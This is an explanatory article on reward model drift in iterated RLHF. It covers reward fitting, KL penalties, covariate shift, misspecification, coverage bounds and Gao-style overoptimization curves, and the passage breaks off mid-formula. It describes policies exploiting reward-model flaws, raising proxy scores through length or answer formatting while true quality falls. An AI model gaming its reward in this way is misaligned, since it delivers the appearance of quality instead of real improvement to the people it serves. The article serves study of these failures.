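# Reward Model Drift in Repeated RLHF, and Why More Compute Does Not Cure It

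## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern form to a 2017 paper in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard way to apply RLHF to language models in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method famous later that year.

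Developers use RLHF for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or helpfulness. It is now one part of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other main parts are imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a math answer or piece of code is correct.

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

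### From demonstrations to comparisons

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Lambert. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The resulting policy, π₀, responds in the right format and is the starting point for the remaining stages of RLHF.

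Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good answers are expensive to write, and that no single "correct" answer captures qualities such as tone and harmlessness. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So instead of collecting more written answers, the next step is to sample two answers to each prompt from π₀ and ask a person which is better. Each judgment is recorded as the prompt x, the preferred answer y₊ and the rejected answer y₋.

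In one such record, which Liu and colleagues take from the public dataset PRISM, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The record doesn't show whether the reason was the name, the caveat or the greater length, and a reward model can learn this only from many other pairs, if at all. A preferred answer is also not necessarily correct, since both answers in a pair may be wrong.

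To train InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Engineers remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a small one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). To train it they need a link between scores and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

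P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer's chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%. It rises to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3.

Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average cross-entropy loss

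L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)).

If the preferred answer scores 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Each pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This factor is 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 points higher and 0.95 when it scores 3 points lower. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely separates.

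The loss depends on how often people prefer each answer, not only on which answer most people prefer. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 73 choose the first answer. The average loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of log(73/27), or about 1. A well-fitted gap therefore predicts how often people will prefer the first answer, and new judgments can be used to test that prediction.

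The scores themselves have no natural zero. Add a constant c to both answers' scores and it disappears from the difference:

(r(x, y₊) + c) − (r(x, y₋) + c) = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋).

Adding a constant c to every reward leaves every probability and loss unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine c. The constant may even vary from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A score of 4 is neither good nor bad by itself, and a 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a 2 on another. If the average score rises from 2 to 5 after engineers replace the reward model, the two averages cannot be compared until the engineers set a common zero, for instance by subtracting each model's score for one reference answer to the same prompt. The size of the gap between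 two scores does matter, because doubling every score would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one.

### Optimizing the policy

With the reward model fixed, the policy trains to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term, the proxy reward, is the average score of the policy's answers. It stands in for the human judgment that developers care about. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the fine-tuned starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

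KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers from the current policy and averaging the natural logarithm of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), which gives a value in nats. At 10 nats, the policy's answers are typically e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as they were under π₀. For an answer of 200 tokens, that is an average of 0.05 nats per token, which makes each token about 5% more probable.

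An answer that was very improbable under π₀ brings a net gain only if its score exceeds its penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from π₀'s answers and may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the reward model's training distribution. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. But the penalty for a given distance from π₀ is the same whether the answers improved or only their scores did.

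For a fixed reward model, the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that were equally probable under π₀ and whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other. With β = 0.1 it becomes 22,000 times as probable. A constant added to all the scores for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and cancels, so the missing zero does no harm here either.

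Nobody can compute this optimum directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Policy-gradient methods approach it in small steps. They sample answers from the current policy, score them, and adjust the parameters so that answers scoring above a baseline become more probable and those scoring below it become less probable. An answer's score minus the baseline is its advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which early RLHF systems used, estimates the baseline with an additional network. It also removes the incentive to keep changing a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a set limit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, doesn't need the additional network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's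 score and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without changing the policy. The system draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Its computation takes place when a user asks a question, not during training, and researchers often run it as a baseline for comparison with PPO. The selected answers follow a different distribution from the policy's, with a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. PPO typically produces a much larger divergence, according to Lambert. A related method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers, often chosen from 10 to 30 samples per prompt.

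### Replacing the judges with a gold reward model

Checking whether a rising score reflects better answers would require asking people repeatedly during training, which is slow and expensive. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, which Ackermann and colleagues and many others have since adopted. A large reward model replaces the human judges and labels the pairs, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the smaller model. Experimenters treat the large model's score, called the gold reward, as the truth, and they can compute it for any answer at any point in the run. They can then plot proxy and gold reward against KL divergence and see where the two curves separate.

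Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reward models with 70 million and 160 million. They deliberately made the gold model much larger because human judgment is presumably more complicated than any reward model, and a small model imitating a large one reproduces that mismatch at a scale a university can afford. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and they set β to 0.0001, a very weak penalty.

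The gold model is a fixed function, however, so its labels do not vary with fatigue or shifting standards, as human labels can. Experiments that use it can show how a reward model becomes less accurate against a fixed target, but they leave out the problems that arise when the judges change or disagree. The gold model also imitates human judgment imperfectly, so a policy that gains gold reward may still be getting worse by human standards.

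### Repeating the round

Iterated RLHF runs the whole procedure several times, as large laboratories now do. Wolf and colleagues set it out as an algorithm, which in its barest form starts from the fine-tuned policy π₀ and, for each round k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, goes as follows:

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the latest policy, πₖ₋₁.
2. Have people, or a gold reward model, mark the better answer in each pair.
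3. Assemble a training set from the new comparisons and, if wanted, those of earlier rounds.
4. Fit a reward model, rₖ, to that set.
5. Optimize a policy against rₖ with a KL penalty, call the result πₖ, and return to step 1.

A single pass through the algorithm is ordinary RLHF. The algorithm does not specify which old comparisons to keep, whether to combine the new reward model with earlier ones, or whether step 5 starts from the last policy or from π₀.

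The comparisons from step 2 are on-policy data, meaning that they concern answers sampled from the current policy. If step 5 continues from the last policy, rₖ was trained on answers from πₖ₋₁ but must score answers from every intermediate policy on the way to πₖ. The reward model, though retrained at the start of each round, therefore starts to go out of date as soon as optimization begins. Taken far enough, optimization leads to overoptimization, where proxy reward still rises but true quality falls.

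When people do the judging, step 2 requires their time, while the other four steps need mainly computation. Lambert puts the cost of serious preference collection at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. RLHF accounts for only part of that compute, since the figure includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

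More hardware allows more optimization steps, more samples per prompt, a larger reward model or more frequent retraining, but it does not by itself supply new human judgments. Does the reward model's score remain a reliable proxy for human judgment as the loop repeats, and does more hardware help keep it reliable?

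## What reward model drift means

Reward model drift is a decline in how well a reward model's scores agree with the intended human judgment on the current policy's answers. For example, a reward model with fixed weights has drifted if it ranks pairs of the policy's answers as people do 75% of the time at the start of a round, but only 65% of the time at the end.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of pairs. They point out that during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other answers may mislead. For drift, the relevant accuracy is therefore

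A(r, J, π) = P[sign(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = J(x, y₁, y₂)],

where x is a random training prompt and y₁ and y₂ are two answers from the current policy π. J is +1 if most people would prefer y₁ and −1 if most would prefer y₂.

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Researchers therefore also measure calibration, which compares the probabilities the scores imply with how often people choose each answer. The usual statistic is expected calibration error. To compute it, they group predictions by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. A reward model that is 90% confident about every pair but right about only 70% of them has an error of 20 percentage points. Drift can appear in accuracy, calibration or both.

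### Answers, scores and judgments

The formula for A has three inputs, and each can change between rounds.

Covariate shift is a change in the answers that the reward model scores. The reward model's weights and people's standards stay the same, but the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the training pairs, and the scores may be less accurate for these answers. This happens within every round, as training changes the policy.

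A version change occurs when engineers retrain the reward model and the new weights give the same answer a different score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a normal part of iterated RLHF, since each policy generates different data and a reward model fitted to the new data diverges from its predecessor. Engineers retrain to raise agreement on current answers. A version change counts as drift only if agreement falls, for instance because the new training set omits older comparisons that are still relevant.

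Target change is a change in people's judgments of the answers. In some pairs, they now prefer the other answer, perhaps because the developer has rewritten the instructions for annotators. The reward model gives the same answers the same scores as before, but some of those scores are now wrong.

All three may happen between one round and the next. Engineers can separate them by changing one input at a time, as in this invented example:

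| Answers from | Reward model | Annotators' instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Old version | Old | 75% |
| New policy | Old version | Old | 66% |
| New policy | New version | Old | 72% |
| New policy | New version | New | 70% |

Covariate shift subtracts 9 points, retraining adds back 6, and the new instructions subtract 2, for a total drift of 5 points. The split can depend on the order of the changes, since new instructions may affect judgments of new answers more than judgments of old ones. In simulations with a gold reward model, target change is always zero.

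### Overoptimization, policy movement and initial error

Overoptimization is a decline in the policy's true quality, while drift is a loss of accuracy in the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that when a policy is optimized against a fixed reward model, its true quality improves at first and then often declines. Ackermann and colleagues treat this decline as a consequence of drift. But drift can occur without overoptimization, since a reward model whose accuracy has fallen from 75% to 65% may still be good enough to improve the policy.

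Overoptimization can also occur without drift. Suppose a policy has two possible answers to each prompt. On 75% of prompts, the reward model gives the higher score to the better answer, and the gap in true quality is 1 point. On the other 25%, it gives the higher score to the worse answer, and the gap is 4 points. Replacing each lower-scoring answer with the higher-scoring one changes average true quality by 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 points. Proxy reward rises even though true quality falls, and the reward model's accuracy stays at 75%.

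Reward model drift is different from change in the policy itself. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not how well the reward model works on the new answers. A policy that learns to put its conclusion first may move many nats while the reward model ranks its answers as accurately as before.

A preference model can also be inaccurate from the start. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) trained a preference model on answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and other models, then compared its choices with those of human assessors on answers from the policy to be trained. Its accuracy was 0.56, close to guessing. The policy's answers differed from the training data, so this was covariate shift. It was not drift over time, because the preference model had never been accurate on them.

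Part of the initial error comes from disagreement among people. If 73% of people prefer one answer in each pair, even a perfect reward model will match only 73% of individual choices. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its reward models were less accurate on pairs of similar quality than on pairs where one answer was clearly better. If a policy's answers become more alike during training, accuracy can fall simply because the pairs are harder to judge. Engineers can rule this out by comparing accuracy only among pairs with equally strong human preferences.

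### Four hard cases

Training is meant to raise the average reward, so a rise alone is not a sign of drift. Developers can check whether the answers have improved by asking people to compare old and new answers to the same prompts. If each new answer scores 3 points higher than the old one, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the new one 95% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, their choices correspond to a gap of log(60/40), or about 0.4 points, so the answers have improved much less than their scores have.

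In mathematics, reference answers make it easy to check whether a reward has led to real improvement. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model that never saw the reference answers. The language model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, so the reward had led to real improvement. Training on the reference answers instead gave almost the same accuracy, 76.9%.

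In a second case, retraining adds a constant, say 3 points, to every score. The average reward jumps, but the constant cancels from both the implied preferences and the policy's training, so there is no drift. Wolf and colleagues standardize rewards before comparing reward models for a similar reason: they want to treat two models as equal if both rank policies in the same order. A constant does matter if engineers use a fixed cutoff, such as keeping only answers with positive scores. Standardizing also hides changes of scale, which do alter the implied preferences. Doubling every score also halves the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

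A reward model's accuracy may fall on new answers while holding steady on an old test set. This is drift, and testing on the old set cannot detect it. If the model's weights are fixed, its accuracy on that set cannot change, because the answers, scores and recorded judgments stay the same.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeated training rounds for chat models in production, compares successive versions of a reward model on successive batches of human preferences. Later versions remained stable or improved slightly on older batches. But on batches collected after their training, reward models were only about 55–60% accurate on "static" chat data and 50–55% on "interactive" chat data. The version from December 29, 2024, whose training data included that day's batch, scored 74.2% (static) and 66.9% (interactive) on it. These results show that a reward model's accuracy on old data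 does not guarantee similar accuracy on new data. They do not isolate the effect of covariate shift, since the prompts and the annotators' standards may also have changed between batches.

Public benchmarks have the same weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, was a much worse predictor of which reward model would produce the best policy than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. RewardBench2 accuracy even correlated negatively with the results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason why equally accurate reward models can have different effects. In the training method it analyzes, reversing the label on a pair changes the gradient by β∇Δ, where Δ is the policy's log-probability margin between the two answers, relative to a reference policy. Some mistakes therefore affect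 the policy more than others, and the ones that matter are those on the current policy's answers. The paper did not measure this effect.

In the last case, the reward model still ranks answers correctly but with the wrong confidence. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first answer in each pair, both before and after the policy changes, but the typical gap in scores grows from 1 to 3. The implied probability that a person prefers the first answer then rises from 73% to 95%. The reward model has drifted because its calibration is much worse, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

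Confidence can also fall too low. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by altering prompts and answers, for example by adding typos or changing the format, and measuring how far the implied probability of the preferred answer drops. A drop from 90% to 55% leaves accuracy unchanged, because the preferred answer still ranks first. Developers also cannot infer calibration from a good benchmark score. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the more accurate reward models on RewardBench2 tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect.

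Whether poor calibration harms the policy depends on how training uses the scores. Best-of-n sampling depends only on which answer scores highest. Policy-gradient methods also use the size of the gaps between scores, so an exaggerated gap can push the policy too hard toward one answer. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for coding agents. When used to choose the best of several attempts, they brought similar improvements of 4.7% and 4.5%. In reinforcement learning, the first produced steady progress, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The first was three times better calibrated, but it was also better at separating successful attempts from failures across the whole range of scores. Success at choosing the best answer is therefore not enough to show that a reward model will work in reinforcement learning, but the experiment does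 not show that poor calibration alone caused the collapse.

### Evidence from shifted prompts and answers

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested how a reward model performs when its inputs no longer resemble its training data. They used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the text encoder DeBERTa, and human comparisons of English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German, and assumed the original preferences still held. The results below for translated text are averages over the three languages.

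| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and made calibration worse. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and slightly improved calibration. A plausible reason is that the two answers in a pair share a prompt, so any error the prompt adds equally to both scores cancels. This matters for RLHF because optimization changes the answers, while the prompts usually come from a fixed set.

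LeVine and colleagues then varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. When they changed a small share of the words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. That improvement is of little use for training, because a reward model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answer is better. The results for translated text resembled those for answers with about 15% of their words changed, where the reward model was overconfident.

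LeVine and colleagues tested one reward model and did not train a policy. They warn that random word changes do not represent any real shift, and that the original preferences may no longer apply to heavily scrambled text. Their results show that a reward model can fail in this way, but not how quickly this happens during RLHF.

Later work has tested shifts closer to those that occur in training. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates new prompts from new answers in controlled tests, and takes the new answers from a different language model instead of a translator. It compares ordinary reward models with the implicit reward models that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) creates by training a policy directly on comparisons. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025),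 the implicit models generalized worse to another model's answers, losing up to 7% in accuracy.

Stronger reward models are also sensitive to small changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edits to the original RewardBench, nearly all designed to preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. In the benchmark's math problems, the correct solution always had its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The reward models had partly learned to recognize the format, which a policy can copy without solving the problem.

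Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a reward model's calibration during reinforcement learning. They calibrated the model on 1,024 labeled answers from other language models, froze it, and tested it on 25,600 answers from the policy as it changed. Its expected calibration error was 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for a judge that used the same underlying model but took its probabilities directly from next-token predictions. The gap between reward and correctness stayed stable over 100 training steps, so a frozen reward model does not always drift noticeably in a short run. But when they trained only on problems that the original policy mostly failed, the reward model gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, and only 17% were.

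## Why a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes

Ackermann and colleagues argue that if a reward model's accuracy falls during a training round, training it on more comparisons before the next round can fail to restore it, even with an unlimited supply, if all the comparisons concern the starting policy's answers.

### Why unlimited old data may not help

Their argument has four steps:

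1. Engineers fit the reward model to answers from the starting policy, π₀. As the number of comparisons grows, its parameters approach θ°, the values with the lowest average loss on π₀'s answers.
2. The reward model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of parameters reproduces human judgment exactly. θ° is therefore a compromise, which accepts errors on answers that π₀ rarely gives in exchange for accuracy on common ones.
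3. Training turns π₀ into a new policy, π′, which gives different answers. The best compromise for those answers is generally a different set of parameters, θ*.
4. The policy still trains on scores from θ°, which fit the answers of π′ less well than scores from θ* would.

If L′ is the average loss on the answers of π′, then L′(θ°) ≥ L′(θ*), because θ* minimizes L′ by definition. Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it does not approach the right value as the sample grows. Here the right value is θ*, but more comparisons of π₀'s answers only bring the estimate closer to θ°. The estimate of the policy gradient depends on the reward model's scores, so it generally becomes inconsistent too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training steps.

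The two losses in the inequality can be equal, so it does not prove that drift occurs. The reward model loses accuracy only if the shift in answers also changes the best compromise. Even then, the extra loss may come from worse calibration rather than lower accuracy.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small simulation. Each "answer" is a point on a plane, and the true reward is a surface with many peaks and dips. The reward model is a neural network with four hidden units, far too few to reproduce that surface. It ranked points near the starting policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away. True reward rose and then declined. Such a small network makes the misspecification severe, so the simulation does not show how common this failure is in language models.

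### An example with answer length

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to explain this kind of failure. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length.

Suppose that the true quality of an answer of L words is

Q(L) = L − L²/400.

A response's quality rises to a maximum of 100 at 200 words and falls back to zero at 400. The starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, with every length equally common. The reward model can only add a fixed number of points per word, so its scores lie on a straight line. It learns from quality ratings by least squares instead of from comparisons, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

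The slope of Q at length L is 1 − L/200. When lengths are evenly spread, the best-fitting line has the same slope as Q at the midpoint of 100 words, which is 0.5. The reward model therefore learns to add about half a point per word from a thousand ratings, and increasing that to a billion only brings its estimate closer to 0.5. The table shows what happens as the policy's answers grow longer than 100 words.

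| Answer length | Promised gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0 |
| 150 words | +25 | +18.75 |
| 200 words | +50 | +25 |
| 250 words | +75 | +18.75 |
| 300 words | +100 | 0 |
| 400 words | +150 | −75 |

The reward model predicts a gain of 100 points when answers grow from 100 to 300 words, but the actual gain is zero. Its ranking accuracy also falls, because it always ranks the longer answer higher. Its accuracy is 100% among answers of 50 to 150 words, where the longer answer is always better. This drops to 50% if the policy writes 150 to 250 words, and to zero at 250 to 350 words, where the longer answer is always worse. Training on Bradley–Terry comparisons would give a somewhat smaller positive slope but the same rankings.

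The best line for answers of 250 to 350 words has a slope of −0.5, the opposite of what the reward model learned. A reward model that can only fit straight lines cannot learn this from ratings of short answers. Gao and colleagues report a real case of this problem from other experiments, in which optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

### If the reward model can represent the truth

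If the reward model also has a term for L², it can represent Q exactly. Enough ratings of answers between 50 and 150 words will then determine the whole curve, including the peak at 200 words, even though no rated answer was that long. The remaining error comes from noise in a finite sample.

That error can still be large. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the reward model learns from 10,000 ratings. Its estimate of the change in quality from 75 to 125 words has a standard error of about 0.17 points, while its estimate of the change from 100 to 300 words has a standard error of 5.4 points. Predicting the second change as precisely as the first would take nearly 1,000 times as many ratings. But this error shrinks toward zero as ratings are added, which the straight line's error never does.

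*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) proves a general version of this result. If the true rule lies within the model class, ordinary fitting on old data gives an error on new data proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. No other method does better by more than a constant factor. For linear regression on d features of equal spread, the error is proportional to (a² + d)/n, where a is the distance the feature averages shift, measured in units of that spread. With 100 features and a shift of 30, this is 1,000/n instead of 100/n, so reaching the same error takes ten times as much data as it would without the shift. Logistic regression behaves similarly, and the Bradley–Terry model reduces to it when scores are linear in the features.

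They also prove that the ordinary fit can be inconsistent if the model is misspecified. Importance weighting, which gives more influence to old examples that resemble the new ones, can then restore consistency.

The strength of Ackermann and colleagues' argument therefore depends on whether real reward models are misspecified. Ge and colleagues expect large models to be flexible enough to come close to the truth, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) argues that misspecification occurs in practice even with very flexible models. One kind of misspecification can occur at any model size. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a model that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce their choices.

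Flexibility also makes it harder to learn the right rule from limited data. Ge and colleagues' theorem requires the data to determine the parameters uniquely and applies only above a minimum sample size. For logistic regression, their minimum grows as the fourth power of the number of features, so 100 features would require on the order of 100 million examples, although they say this figure may be higher than necessary. A reward model with billions of parameters and 100,000 comparisons is far from meeting these conditions. Many settings of its parameters may fit the old answers equally well but give different scores to new ones, so the model might fail to learn human judgment even if it can represent it.

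Results from actual training runs are mixed. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compared a fixed reward model with one that adapted to the policy's latest answers during PPO, without new labels. The adapted model led to higher true reward, which suggests that the change in answers had been doing harm. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no noticeable drift in their frozen reward model over 100 steps. Answers grew longer without any increase in reward, so the policy did not exploit length as in the example above.

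### Coverage and the limits of the KL penalty

Even a well-specified reward model needs training data that covers the answers it will score. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a number on this. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

|average proxy reward − average true reward| ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the training distribution),

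where both averages are over the current policy's answers. The coverage coefficient C measures how far the current policy has moved from the distribution that supplied the training data. To compute C, take the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability in the training distribution, square it, average over the training distribution, and take the square root. If the policy has not moved, C is 1.

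For best-of-n sampling from the policy that supplied the training data, C² is n²/(2n − 1), assuming no ties between scores. With n = 16, C is 2.9, so if a reward model's typical error is 0.05, its estimate of the average reward can be off by at most 0.14. With n = 1,000, C is 22 and the limit is 1.1, which is no help when rewards range from 0 to 1, because the estimate can't be off by more than 1 anyway.

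In general, C is at least e^(KL/2), so it is at least 148 when the KL is 10 nats. The actual error may be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the policy moves exactly toward the answers that the reward model misjudges. But optimization does favor answers with high scores, including those scored high by mistake.

The bound also shows how misspecification differs from a shortage of data. If the reward model is well specified and C stays finite, more comparisons drive the training error, and therefore the bound, toward zero. If the reward model is misspecified, the training error levels off at a positive value, which C then multiplies.

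Language models give every possible answer a probability above zero, so their coverage is formally complete. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Importance of Online Data* why this offers little protection. A policy may stay close to π₀ in KL divergence and still make some answers far more common. With a KL limit of 1 nat, an answer that the new policy gives 10% of the time may be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as it was under π₀, where its probability would have been about 5 in a million. Engineers who sample two answers per prompt would almost never see it, so the reward model would have to score it without direct evidence.

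The damage depends on how large the reward model's rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a KL limit guarantees good outcomes if the errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model.

Suppose a policy answers as π₀ does 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks from the most overrated e⁻¹⁰⁰ fraction of π₀'s output. Its KL divergence from π₀ is only about 0.09 nats. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which is light-tailed, these answers are overrated by about 14 points, and the average proxy reward rises by about 0.014. If the chance of an error larger than s falls only as 1/s², they are overrated by at least e⁵⁰ points, and the average rises by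 more than 10¹⁸. Real reward models do not produce such large scores, and engineers can clip them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that real errors are probably not independent of quality, in which case the reassuring result for light tails does not apply.

### Overoptimization curves

None of these arguments predicts how far a policy can move before its true quality declines. Gao and colleagues measured this using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and optimized a policy against each proxy with either best-of-n or PPO. In most PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so it did not limit how far the policy moved.

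They found that the gain in gold reward followed a simple formula for each method. With d = √KL,

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how much the policy gains from moving, and β how quickly that benefit wears off. Each method has its own values. The gain is largest where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, this means

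α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²) and R = α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, it means

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1), KL = e^(2α/β − 2) and R = βe^(α/β − 1).

In reinforcement learning with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the policy reaches e³, or about 20 nats. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.35, the peak moves to 41 nats and the gain there rises to 2.24.

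| KL (nats) | Gold gain, β = 0.4 | Gold gain, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 40 | 1.66 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| 200 | −0.84 | 1.03 |

In reinforcement learning, reducing β by one-eighth doubles the divergence at which the gain peaks, but raises the peak gain by only 25%. For best-of-n, the same reduction raises the peak divergence by only 31%. The reinforcement learning curve is fairly flat near its peak. With β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 20 nats, and stopping at 10 or 40 nats instead loses less than 8% of it. But at e² times the peak divergence, or about 148 nats, the gain falls to zero.

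Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite at d = 0. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem, but the new formula predicted the results at larger distances much less accurately.

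The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts vary much more. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which had the highest gold score of all, at 0.55.

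### Why true quality falls

Random error in the scores is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that each point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

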